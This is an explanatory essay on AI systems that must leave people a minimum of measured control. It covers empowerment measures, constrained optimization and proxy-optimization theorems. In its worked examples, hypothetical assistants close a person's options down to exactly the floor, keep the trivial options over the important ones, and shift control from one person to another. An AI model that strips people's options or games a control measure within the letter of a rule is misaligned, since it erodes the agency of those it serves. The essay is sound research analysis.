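# When an AI must leave people a minimum of control: why optimizers settle at the minimum, and what margins can do

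## What a floor on human control is

A floor on human control is a rule that lets an AI pursue its task in whatever way earns the most task reward, provided that people keep at least a fixed amount of control over their own situation. The task reward is a number that the AI maximizes and that does not include human control. Human control is how much a person can bring about by choosing, according to some measure, and the floor is the lowest value of that measure that the AI may leave people with. An AI managing a family's money under this rule could sell assets and close accounts wherever that raised the return, as long as the family still had enough choices open to them afterwards.

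The worry behind the rule is that capable systems may take options away from people without anyone intending it. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that this can happen even when an AI faithfully serves what people intend, and that preserving human agency should therefore be a separate optimization target. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention a floor as one way to set such a target. An AI could optimize some other quantity, provided that long-term human power does not drop below its starting value. They warn that this problem may have no solution. If a person's control is already shrinking for reasons the AI can't affect, such as an illness, no plan can keep it at its starting level.

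A floor set somewhat below the present level of control runs into that difficulty less often. It also leaves a gap between the control people have and the control the rule guarantees them, and within that gap only the task reward counts. People disagree about how an AI will act within the gap and whether that is a problem.

### Guaranteeing control or maximizing it

A different line of work has the AI maximize human control. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that is rewarded in training for increasing the influence of a person's actions on future events. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to infer the person's goals, which people act against, change, or do not know. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its coding assistant learns to write the parts of a program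 that a language model can easily predict, and so leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

An AI of this kind always treats more control as better, so it can keep giving options to people who would rather commit to one and live with the consequences. It can also take control from others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small simulated grid worlds. They found that a bystander had less control than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

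A floor reverses the roles, making human control a limit and the task the objective. This change alone does not protect the bystander, because a floor protects only the people whose control the measure includes.

### Two measures of control

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that any animal or robot would do well to increase, whatever its body or task. One of their starting points was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is too crude as a general measure, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. They therefore used channel capacity from information theory, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a received signal can carry about the signal sent. They treated a sequence of actions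 as the signal sent and the agent's sensor reading some steps later as the signal received, and called the capacity between the two "empowerment". Later work often replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world.

A person facing four buttons, each of which opens a different door, has a channel capacity of log2(4) = 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, only three results are distinguishable, and capacity falls to log2(3), about 1.6 bits. If all four open the same door, capacity is zero. Unreliable buttons also lower capacity. Two perfect buttons that open different doors would give 1 bit, but if each opens the right door only nine times in ten, and the other door otherwise, they give about 0.53 bits.

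Capacity measures the best use someone could make of their actions, whatever they actually do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Yang and colleagues use a variant, "effective empowerment", which calculates the information from people's actual behaviour. It is easier to estimate, but it would make an odd floor, because a settled habit would register as a loss of control. A person who always presses the same button has an effective empowerment of zero, however many doors the other buttons would open.

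Neither version refers to anything a person might want. Heitzig and Potham build their alternative, goal-attainment power, from a list of possible goals, each of which is a condition that the world could satisfy. For each goal g they estimate C(g), the chance that the person would attain g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate rests on a model of how people behave, mistakes included, and on what the AI itself is going to do. Power is then

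log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

If someone is sure to attain whichever of k goals they choose, the chance for each goal is 1, so the chances sum to k and the person's power is log2(k) bits. Eight such goals give 3 bits. Goals the person cannot reach add nothing. The bits from independent decisions add up, so a free choice among eight jobs and a free choice among four cities give 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

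The exponent ζ controls how much the power score favours reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes give a sum of 2, which is 1 bit. The coin tosses make four outcomes available, each with probability one half. If ζ were 1, their sum would also be 2, and a person with either choice would count as equally powerful. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, each of the four outcomes contributes (1/2)² = 1/4, so the sum is 1 and the score is zero bits.

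Because people make mistakes, giving them more options can reduce their power. In one case Heitzig and Potham analyse, a person picks the intended item from a menu less reliably as the menu grows, and power peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β expresses how well the person chooses. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the peak is at 19 items, where the person's power is about 2.4 bits, compared with 4.2 bits for someone who never makes a mistake. Channel capacity has no such peak because it is defined by the best possible use of every item.

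The choice of measure can decide what a floor protects. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a robot can connect a person's controls either to four goals or to a board of seven switches that have no bearing on any goal. At each of three steps, the board offers the person eight distinguishable moves (flip one of the seven switches, or leave them alone), so capacity is 3 × log2(8) = 9 bits, although every goal is out of reach. With the goals connected, the person can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 distinguishable histories and a capacity of about 3.7 bits.

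A floor of 5 bits of channel capacity would thus permit the useless board and forbid the arrangement that works. Goal-attainment power ranks the two correctly, giving the working arrangement 2 bits and the board minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. This is a strong reason to set the floor on goal-attainment power instead. Its weakness is that somebody has to supply the list of goals and the model of the person, and Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce lists and models that are convenient but inaccurate.

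### The optimization problem

Let π stand for a plan, R(π) for the task reward that the plan can expect to earn, H(π) for the measured human control that it leaves, and F for the floor. The AI's problem is:

maximize R(π) over all plans π, subject to H(π) ≥ F.

Safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error under safety limits, has a standard model for problems like this, the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a decision-maker moves through the states of some world, choosing an action in each and collecting reward along the way. The probabilities of the next state, known or unknown, depend only on the present state and the action. The constrained version adds a second stream of numbers, called costs. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to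 find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost does not exceed a given limit. Later rewards and costs count for less than earlier ones. The model predates its use in AI safety. Routledge describes Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject as dealing with a single controller that has several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput.

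The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a robot that must avoid collisions to show why it is useful to keep cost separate from reward. If a collision subtracts 100 points from the reward, the robot may still collide whenever it expects to gain more than 100 points by doing so. With a limit on cost, extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the limit, because the robot must choose among policies that stay within it.

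A floor fits the model once the sign is reversed. If the cost is the number of bits of control that a person has lost since the start, the cost limit is the number of bits that the AI may take. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) instead states the limits directly as lower bounds, which gives the problem exactly the form written above. The fit is loose because the usual limit applies to the expected total cost over a whole run. As *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out, this is weaker than a limit that holds at every moment.

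### An assistant with 32 options to look after

Suppose an assistant runs a person's affairs and keeps N courses of action open for them, such as bookings it could still cancel and job offers it has yet to decline. Each open course requires deposits, reminders and time that the assistant cannot schedule for anything else, so let the task reward be 100 − 2N. The person can take up any one of the N courses with certainty, and each leads somewhere different, so channel capacity and goal-attainment power give the same value for the person's control, log2(N) bits. The person starts with 32 courses, and the floor is 3 bits.

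| Courses open (N) | Human control (bits) | Task reward | Bits above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 36 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 68 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 84 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 92 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 98 | −3 |

Without a floor, the best plan closes every course but one, which gives a task reward of 98 and leaves the person no control. An AI that maximized control would instead keep adding courses beyond 32. At 64 courses, the person would have 6 bits of control and the task reward would be −28.

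Slack is the distance between the present level of control and the floor. The person starts with 2 bits of it. Each course that the assistant closes adds 2 points, so the best permitted plan closes 24 of them and stops at N = 8, with a reward of 84 and no slack. A limit is a binding constraint when the best permitted plan meets it exactly. Fan and colleagues prove that the limit in a constrained Markov decision process binds whenever every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it.

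A floor does not bind if the plan would be the same without it. Suppose the person's work called for variety, so that the task reward was highest with 20 courses open. The assistant would stop at 20, leaving the person about 4.3 bits, which is above the floor of 3.

The multiplier is the task reward gained per unit by which the floor is lowered. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive it as the rate at which the best attainable value changes when a limit loosens slightly. For the assistant, h bits of control mean 2^h open courses and a task reward of 100 − 2 × 2^h. If we treat N as continuous, lowering h raises the reward at a rate of 2 × 2^h × ln 2 points per bit. At the floor, where 2^h = 8, the multiplier is 2 × 8 × ln 2, or about 11.1 points per bit.

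That rate holds only near the floor. Lowering the floor by a tenth of a bit gains about 1.1 points, as the multiplier implies, but lowering it by a whole bit, from eight courses to four, gains 8. Raising the floor to 4 bits would lose 16 points, because the fourth bit adds eight courses, twice as many as the third. Each further bit of control therefore loses more points than the one before.

Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, under conditions that convex problems usually meet, a positive multiplier implies that the best plan sits exactly at the limit, and any slack at the best plan implies a multiplier of zero. The assistant whose reward peaks at 20 courses has slack, so its multiplier is zero and lowering the floor would not increase its reward.

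## The view that using the whole allowance is correct

An assistant that closes courses until only eight remain is within its rule, and on one view it also serves the rule's purpose. Whoever set the floor at 3 bits judged that 3 bits give a person enough control. By that judgment, keeping 16 courses open would give up 16 points of task reward for extra control that nobody needed.

Safe reinforcement learning treats its limits in this way, although the research concerns safety costs rather than human control. As early as 1985, Beutler and Ross's *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* maximized average reward under a hard limit on average cost. Researchers now often call this limit a budget, and some of them treat an unspent budget as a shortcoming. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) says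 that the less cautious of two versions of an algorithm, which earned more reward as a result, made better use of the available budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise describes its system's cautious fallback policy as safe but poor in performance.

There is a good argument for using the whole allowance. If engineers set a cost limit of 25 and the system aims for 15, they are running a stricter limit than they chose, and they may not know it. A limit also expresses something that a reward cannot. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, outside trivial cases, no single reward function ranks policies the same way as an instruction to maximize one quantity while keeping another above a threshold. Designers who want every unit of cost to count can include a penalty for each unit in the reward. Those who set a limit instead have chosen to ignore differences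 in cost below it.

### The boundary theorem

A theorem by Fan and colleagues supports this view. It covers constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. As before, R(π) is the expected reward of a policy π. K(π) is its expected cost, and d is the cost limit. If at least one policy stays within the limit, but every policy with the highest reward overall exceeds it, then every policy with the highest reward among those within the limit has K(π) = d.

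The proof works by mixing two policies. Each policy spends some share of discounted time taking each action in each state, and its expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. If we average the shares of two policies, some third policy has those averaged shares, so its expected reward and cost are the averages of theirs.

Now suppose, contrary to the theorem, that a best permitted policy π* has a cost below d. Let π₀ be a policy with the highest reward overall, which by assumption costs more than d. Its reward must be strictly higher than that of π*, because otherwise π* would itself be a best policy overall, and it meets the limit. Give π₀ a weight of λ and π* a weight of 1 − λ. The mixture has

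reward (1 − λ)R(π*) + λR(π₀), which is more than R(π*), and

cost (1 − λ)K(π*) + λK(π₀), which is at most d as long as λ ≤ (d − K(π*)) / (K(π₀) − K(π*)).

That bound on λ is greater than zero, so some mixture meets the limit and earns more than π*. This contradicts the assumption that π* was the best permitted policy.

Suppose the allowance is 25, one policy uses 15 and earns 20, and the best unrestricted policy uses 65 and earns 30. A mixture of the two stays within the allowance if the weight λ on the unrestricted policy is at most (25 − 15) / (65 − 15) = 0.2. At that weight the mixture uses all 25 and earns 22, so the first policy was not the best one permitted.

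Mixing need not make behaviour erratic. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages, an optimal policy under K limits needs to randomize in at most K states. With one limit, the system can therefore act predictably in every state except at most one.

### Whether the proof carries over to human control

The proof assumes that the constrained quantity adds up over time, as costs do. Human control does not obviously do so, but a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that a plan π* leaves people more control than the floor F, and that the unrestricted best plan π₀ leaves them less. Suppose also that the AI tosses a weighted coin at the start, following π₀ with probability λ and π* otherwise. The expected task reward is a weighted average of the two plans' rewards, so it beats that of π* for any λ above zero.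 If control changes continuously as λ rises from zero, a small enough λ still leaves people above F. The best permitted plan can therefore leave people more control than F only if even a tiny chance of following π₀ makes measured control jump.

It may jump, because control depends on what the AI would do in situations that never occur. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, the robot is part of the surroundings that determine how much a person's actions can achieve. In one simulation, a laser bars the person's way, and the person's channel capacity is highest when the robot stands where its body blocks the beam. Goal-attainment power also depends on the AI's policy, and Heitzig and Potham count even goals that nobody holds. If a person never asks for the accounts, an assistant that would hand them over earns the same task reward and passes through the same situations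 as one that would refuse, but it leaves the person with more control.

Some measures avoid this difficulty. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* discusses "modal" tasks, which are scored on what is possible rather than on what happens. One example is an instruction always to be able to return to the starting point. In any one fixed environment, an ordinary reward function can replace such a score, so a floor on the score would be an ordinary limit and the boundary theorem would apply unchanged. For a person, however, the AI is part of the environment, and when it changes its plan, it changes what is possible for that person. The environment is therefore fixed only if the measure takes the AI's later behaviour as given.

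Without that assumption, one step of the proof fails. Fan and colleagues merge the two policies into one, whose behavior in each state depends on how often each of the two takes each action there. Suppose that under π* the person never has a reason to ask for the accounts, but the assistant would hand them over if asked. Under π₀, the assistant trades recklessly, the person asks for the accounts, and the assistant refuses. Only π₀ reaches the state in which the person has asked. If that state doesn't record why they asked, the merged policy refuses there however small λ is, so the person's chance of taking back the accounts drops at once from certainty to zero.

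Tossing the coin at the start repairs the argument if the AI remembers the result and follows the chosen plan throughout. If the person cannot see the coin, their chance of attaining any goal is the weighted average of their chances under the two plans. Goal-attainment power varies continuously with those chances, which is one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms. For the person with 32 open courses, suppose the assistant has a 1 percent chance of following the plan that closes all but one. One course is certain to stay open, and each of the other 31 has a 0.99 chance of staying open, so with ζ = 2 the person's power is log2(1 + 31 × 0.99²), or about 4.97 bits instead of 5. The expected task reward rises from 36 to 36.62.

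Channel capacity is also continuous. *Convex programming in optimal control and information theory* (2017) uses a proof from *Continuity of quantum channel capacities* (2008) to give an explicit bound on how much capacity can change when the probabilities connecting actions to results change. For a person with 32 actions and 32 possible results, the bound implies that replacing those probabilities with others one time in a thousand changes capacity by less than 0.07 bits.

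Control can still jump in two kinds of case. The first occurs when a measure counts only guaranteed options. An assistant with a 1 percent chance of closing 31 courses leaves one guaranteed course, so the score falls from 5 bits to zero. The second involves promises. Heitzig and Potham show that an AI which maximizes human power will generally bind itself in advance, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. An AI that intends to follow another plan one time in a thousand cannot make the same promise, and if people then stop relying on it entirely, their control may fall sharply. Apart from such cases, the boundary theorem holds for a floor on either measure, as long as the AI is free to randomize.

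### Turning unused budget into reward

The theorem describes the best possible policy. A learning system approaches it in small steps, each of which adjusts the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, and it may stop too soon. Fan and colleagues therefore ask what a policy could gain from the budget it has not used. Let g_r be the reward gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises reward fastest, and let g_c be the same for cost. When the two directions partly agree, a small step along g_c raises both, and the reward gained per unit of extra cost is

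⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²,

the inner product of the gradients divided by the squared length of the cost gradient.

With two parameters, g_r = (3, 4) and g_c = (2, 0), the rate is 6/4 = 1.5 points of reward per unit of budget. A policy with 10 units of unused budget could spend 5 of them and gain about 7.5 points while staying within the limit. This local approximation is reliable only when the unused budget is small relative to how sharply the gradients bend. If the two gradients oppose each other, spending more of the budget this way lowers the reward, so unused budget is not always a missed opportunity.

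Their learning method, boundary-seeking policy gradient, builds each step from two parts. The first is the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed. In the example this is (3, 4) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4), which raises reward and, to a first approximation, leaves cost unchanged. The second part moves the cost towards the limit in proportion to its distance from it. If the policy is 10 units under the limit and this part's strength is 0.1, it adds (1, 0), making the whole step (1, 4). At 10 units over the limit it subtracts (1, 0), making the step (−1, 4). The method therefore moves the cost towards the limit from either side, while the first part keeps raising reward.

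The same step can be written as g_r − λg_c, where λ is now the weight on cost. In the example, λ is 1 when the policy is under the limit and 2 when it is over. The boundary-seeking method calculates λ directly from the two gradients and the gap to the limit, so it does not have to learn it. Many other methods learn λ but do not let it go below zero, and once it reaches zero it no longer pushes a policy that is under the limit towards the limit. In the boundary-seeking method, λ can become negative, which in effect rewards the policy for incurring cost.

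Fan and colleagues prove that, if gradients are exact and the cost gradient is never zero, the gap between cost and limit shrinks to zero from either side. Their bound on the average squared gap over T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. If the parameters settle, they settle at a point on the limit where no small move along it would raise reward to first order.

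This convergence proof does not require the limit to bind, which matters for the assistant whose task reward peaks at 20 open courses. That assistant can adjust only the number of courses, so removing the component along the cost gradient leaves nothing of the reward gradient. The rest of the step would keep closing courses until the person had eight, and each closure below 20 would lower the task reward. Steering to the limit makes sense only after someone has established that the best plan lies there.

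The experimental evidence comes from a single simulated task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0, in which a robot must reach goal positions while avoiding hazardous areas. Fan and colleagues built their method on proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, and estimated the gap to the cost limit from a learned prediction of cost and recent runs. They compared it with CRPO, which improves reward when the policy meets the limit and reduces cost when it doesn't, and ESPO, which combines the reward and cost gradients into one direction. The boundary-seeking method earned the highest reward, with costs close to the limit, while the other two stayed well below it.

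This result is what the theory predicts, but it comes from one task, and Fan and colleagues do not conclude that their method would win elsewhere. Their convergence proofs do not cover the practical version, which uses estimated and rescaled gradients. They also introduce a measure of success, the absolute distance between cost and limit, which scores a policy one unit over the limit the same as one that is one unit under it. If the limit were a floor on human control, a policy that leaves a person too little control could score as well as one that leaves enough.

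### When the limit does not bind

A limit doesn't change the best plan if that plan already falls within it. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* gives an example in which an agent queries one of two servers at each step, at a cost of 2 for one and 1 for the other, and earns more for faster responses. In one set of simulations, the average reward was 20.94 with a budget of 4.16, 22.10 with a budget of 4.47, 24.43 with a budget of 7, and 24.80 with no limit. Each extra unit of budget therefore added about 3.7 to the reward between the first two budgets and about 0.9 between the second and third. Once the budget was large enough for the unrestricted policy, increasing it further added nothing. The corresponding case for a floor on control is a task for which people's options are useful, like the work that called for 20 open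 courses.

An AI that must choose among a few discrete plans may also stop above the floor. Suppose the assistant can buy only packages that keep 32, 12 or 4 courses open, and each larger package includes the courses in the smaller ones. With a floor of 3 bits, the best permitted package has 12 courses, which leaves the person about 3.6 bits and earns 76 points. If the assistant could randomize between this package and the package of 4, it would choose the smaller one with a probability of about 29 percent. That would lower the person's goal-attainment power to exactly 3 bits and raise the expected reward to about 80.7 points.

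Designers have reasons to forbid such gambles. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects that randomized policies can behave undesirably, as when a self-driving car changes lanes at random. Randomizing also stops being useful if the limit applies at every moment of every possible run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that under such limits a deterministic policy can always match the reward of a randomized one while using the same amount of the allowance. The best deterministic policy may leave some of the allowance unused, just as the most valuable set of whole items that fits in a knapsack may leave some room.

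The slack in these cases depends only on which plans happen to exist. If a package of 9 courses became available, the assistant would switch to it and the person would lose three more courses. Raising the floor from 3 bits to 3.6 would rule out the package of 12, and the assistant would have to keep all 32 courses open.

Finally, training may end before the system has found the best permitted plan, as it apparently did for the two baselines on the navigation task. The system may also be unable to represent that plan. The boundary theorem covers all stationary policies, meaning those that choose based only on the current state, and Fan and colleagues extend it to a restricted class only if that class contains a policy that does equally well. A small neural network might be unable to represent such a policy, and the best one it can represent could then lie inside the limit. Slack from either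 cause is no more dependable, since longer training or a larger network may remove it.

### Who owns the slack

McMahan illustrates constrained problems with a car that looks for the fastest fixed route on which it will not run out of fuel. If the car could arrive sooner by burning more fuel, the fuel left in its tank is a missed opportunity, and using it would make nobody worse off. But the 24 courses of action that the assistant closes were things the person could still have done, like cancelling a booking or accepting a job, and the person had all of them before the assistant began. Slack above a floor on control consists of somebody's options, unlike an unused budget for a resource like fuel, which belongs to nobody. A proof that the best plan uses up the slack therefore does not show that the AI was entitled to it.

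A defender can answer that safety costs sometimes fall on people too. If the cost is the expected number of collisions with pedestrians, every unused unit spares someone an injury. Safe reinforcement learning still uses the whole budget, because people should decide how many collisions are tolerable when they set the limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) treats the budget as the control for caution, with a smaller budget producing a more conservative policy. On this view, anyone who wants to protect the options above the floor should raise the floor. With a floor of 4 bits, the assistant would keep 16 courses open, and with 5 bits it would keep all 32 open. An AI that voluntarily held back under a floor of 3 bits might preserve some of the same courses, but nobody would have decided how many, and a better optimizer could later close them.

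## The view that a floor gives away everything above it

Critics can accept the boundary theorem and draw the opposite conclusion. If the best permitted plan uses up the slack, a floor of 3 bits protects only those 3 bits, and the AI will take any human control above them whenever that helps with its task. The argument comes from research on objectives that leave out something people care about, and it applies to floors because the task reward leaves out human control.

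### Variables that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, they may find the result highly undesirable. This can happen even when the objective does not favour extremes, as long as changing a neglected variable frees something the objective can use. For example, an AI whose goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible would make each face tiny, because small faces use less material. Size is not part of the objective, so shrinking the faces further would always help the AI make more of them.

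Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this problem "edge instantiation". The highest-scoring solution tends to lie at the edge of what is possible, where it no longer resembles what people had in mind. He expects simple repairs to fail, because forbidding one extreme moves the optimum to another. Suppose an AI earns reward for every bucket of water it puts in a cauldron, so it floods the building. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to move the water. If they instead offer a fixed reward for a cauldron that holds at least four buckets, the AI may refill the cauldron by ever more elaborate means to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

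A floor on human control is a repair of this kind. It rules out the extreme at which people have no control, and the optimum moves to the floor. It is a better repair than the 50-kilogram rule because it limits a result rather than a method, so it still counts the loss of control when an assistant gets another program to close a person's accounts. But a floor can't rule out a plan that scores well on the measure and leaves people little control that matters to them.

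According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, such plans arise when an AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, the world is too complicated for designers to list every close substitute for a forbidden plan, and the designers have no exact criterion of success. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that someone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role. Chess is too large for such a check, but its rules define winning exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches. The options in a person's life are as hard to list as chess positions, and nobody has an exact definition of which ones are worth having.

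Eurisko, a program created by Douglas Lenat, met a minimum requirement in this way when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, which met the requirement and gave it a useful reserve. The organizers later changed the rules.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that neglected variables are likely to go to extremes only if the AI knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty could lead an assistant to keep some of a person's options open, in case the task needs them later. But the assistant would keep them only because they might be useful to the task, and it may close them as it learns what the task needs.

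A modest goal might also seem to remove the pressure. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should produce 15 widgets, not as many as it can. If v is the number it produces and the penalty is the squared distance from 15, the expected score is

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary production can bring the second term to zero. After that, the AI can raise its score only by making output more predictable, and people who are free to interfere with production make it less predictable. The AI therefore still has a reason to take away their options, and with a floor in place it could keep removing them down to the floor.

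### When an omission does unlimited harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L numerical attributes, and people's utility U rises with each one. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they cannot all be high at once. This limit is expressed by a function C, which rises with every attribute and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

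Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

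Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility starts at 18. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20, which it reaches when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy keeps rising after that, and is highest when revenue and engagement are each √50, or about 7.1, and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

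Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy has its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. This does not yet show that anyone is worse off, because the lowest values might be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any proxy and any level of utility u, however low, the robot will eventually bring utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. To prove this, they take all the states with utility of at least u and pick the one with the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can lower the omitted attribute and raise an included one, which gives a higher score than any of those states. A robot that pursues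 the highest score must therefore leave them all.

The proof depends on four conditions:

- The proxy omits an attribute. If it covered all of them, lowering any attribute would count against the score.
- The attributes share resources. Otherwise, lowering one would free nothing for the others.
- The possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, whatever the value of u. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Without this condition, a trade might remain worthwhile forever.
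- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Otherwise it may reach its lowest value before much harm has occurred.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the last two conditions with pairs of attributes, x and y. In one example, x + y cannot exceed 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit the robot moves from x to y subtracts 1 from utility and adds 2, so utility keeps rising however far the robot goes. Diminishing returns prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further assumptions, the compactness condition holds if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

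In Neth's other example, utility is x + y, but the robot maximizes a proxy, x. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The robot ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25. If both attributes began at 3, utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25, but if both began at 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25. If y had no lower limit, the robot would keep lowering it to raise x, but x could never exceed log2(20), or about 4.32. Utility would therefore fall without limit in exchange for an increase of less than 0.1 in x.

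Human control above a floor can be treated as an omitted attribute in this model, because the task reward does not count it. The deposits, reminders and time that keep a person's options open are resources the assistant could use for the task. Control therefore falls to its lowest allowed value, which is the floor. The boundary theorem reaches the same conclusion by assuming that the AI can randomize between plans, whereas this model assumes that the AI can always exchange a little control for a little reward.

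### Which options survive

A floor on a total score also lets the AI choose which options a person keeps, because the score fixes only how many. The number of bits does not show this drawback. So far, each of the 32 courses of action has required 2 points of upkeep from the assistant, and the courses have been interchangeable. Suppose instead that the courses are as follows, with the same total upkeep of 64 points.

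| Courses the person can take up | Open now | Upkeep of each (points) | Open under the best permitted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one of three job offers | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Move to one of three flats | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Begin one of two medical treatments | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Receive a parcel in one of 24 time slots | 24 | 1 | 8 |

Keeping the jobs, flats and treatments would leave eight courses open, which is 3 bits, and would earn 100 − 40 = 60 points. Keeping eight delivery slots would also leave 3 bits but would earn 92. Important options, such as those affecting the person's career or health, tend to need more upkeep, so an assistant looking for the 3 bits with the least upkeep discards them first. Even if every course needed the same upkeep, the person could end up with either set, because the assistant would be indifferent between them.

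Neth points out that a proxy can go wrong without omitting anything, as when someone gives two things equal weight in a sum because they don't know the correct weights. A count of options makes this mistake when it gives a time slot the same weight as a job. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine how bad the results can be when a score includes everything people care about but makes the wrong trade-offs. They call a state optimizing if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that when the range of possible states is bounded, a score that rises with every attribute can still be highest at the optimizing state people like least.

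Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction. For some scores that rise with both, the best plan serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. They prove only that such scores exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Under a floor, a bad score doesn't have to arise by accident in training, because equal weighting is built into both measures of control. The AI then chooses by task reward among all the sets of options that score 3 bits.

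A better list of goals would help. If the list used for goal-attainment power counted "receive the parcel" as one goal, the person would have nine goals and about 3.2 bits. A floor of 3 bits would then require eight of the nine. The highest-reward way to comply keeps one delivery slot and seven of the eight important courses, for a reward of 64. Channel capacity can't be corrected this way, because it counts every distinguishable result.

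Designers could also set a separate floor for each kind of option, for example by requiring the assistant to keep at least two job offers open. The assistant would still choose which two, and it would keep those that needed the least upkeep. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* goes further by modeling agency as a set of goals and penalizing the loss of any one of them, so that a new goal cannot make up for a lost one. In the strictest version, which allows no loss, the assistant would have to keep every course open, including time slots, and would earn only 36 points.

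The same substitution can occur between people. Suppose the assistant looks after Ana and Ben, who have 32 courses each, and the floor is 6 bits for the two of them together. The assistant loses 2 points for each course it keeps open for Ana and half a point for each it keeps open for Ben. It loses the fewest points, 16, if it reaches the floor by leaving Ana 4 courses and Ben 16. Leaving them 8 each would lose 20 points. Ana ends up with 2 of the 6 bits because keeping her courses open loses more points.

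Heitzig and Potham warn that even an AI that maximizes human power may shift it from one person to another, or from one time to another. Their way of combining people's power already strongly penalizes inequality, which they justify by appeal to minimal individual rights. A separate floor for each person would secure such rights more directly. If each person were guaranteed 3 bits, Ana would keep 8 courses.

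### What the floor still guarantees

Defenders of floors can reply that the main theorem does not apply when there is a floor. The theorem predicts unlimited harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and a floor limits how far it can fall. This matters most for goal-attainment power, which could otherwise fall towards minus infinity. With a floor at 3 bits, someone who starts with 5 bits can lose at most 2, however capable the AI is, and everyone can know that limit in advance.

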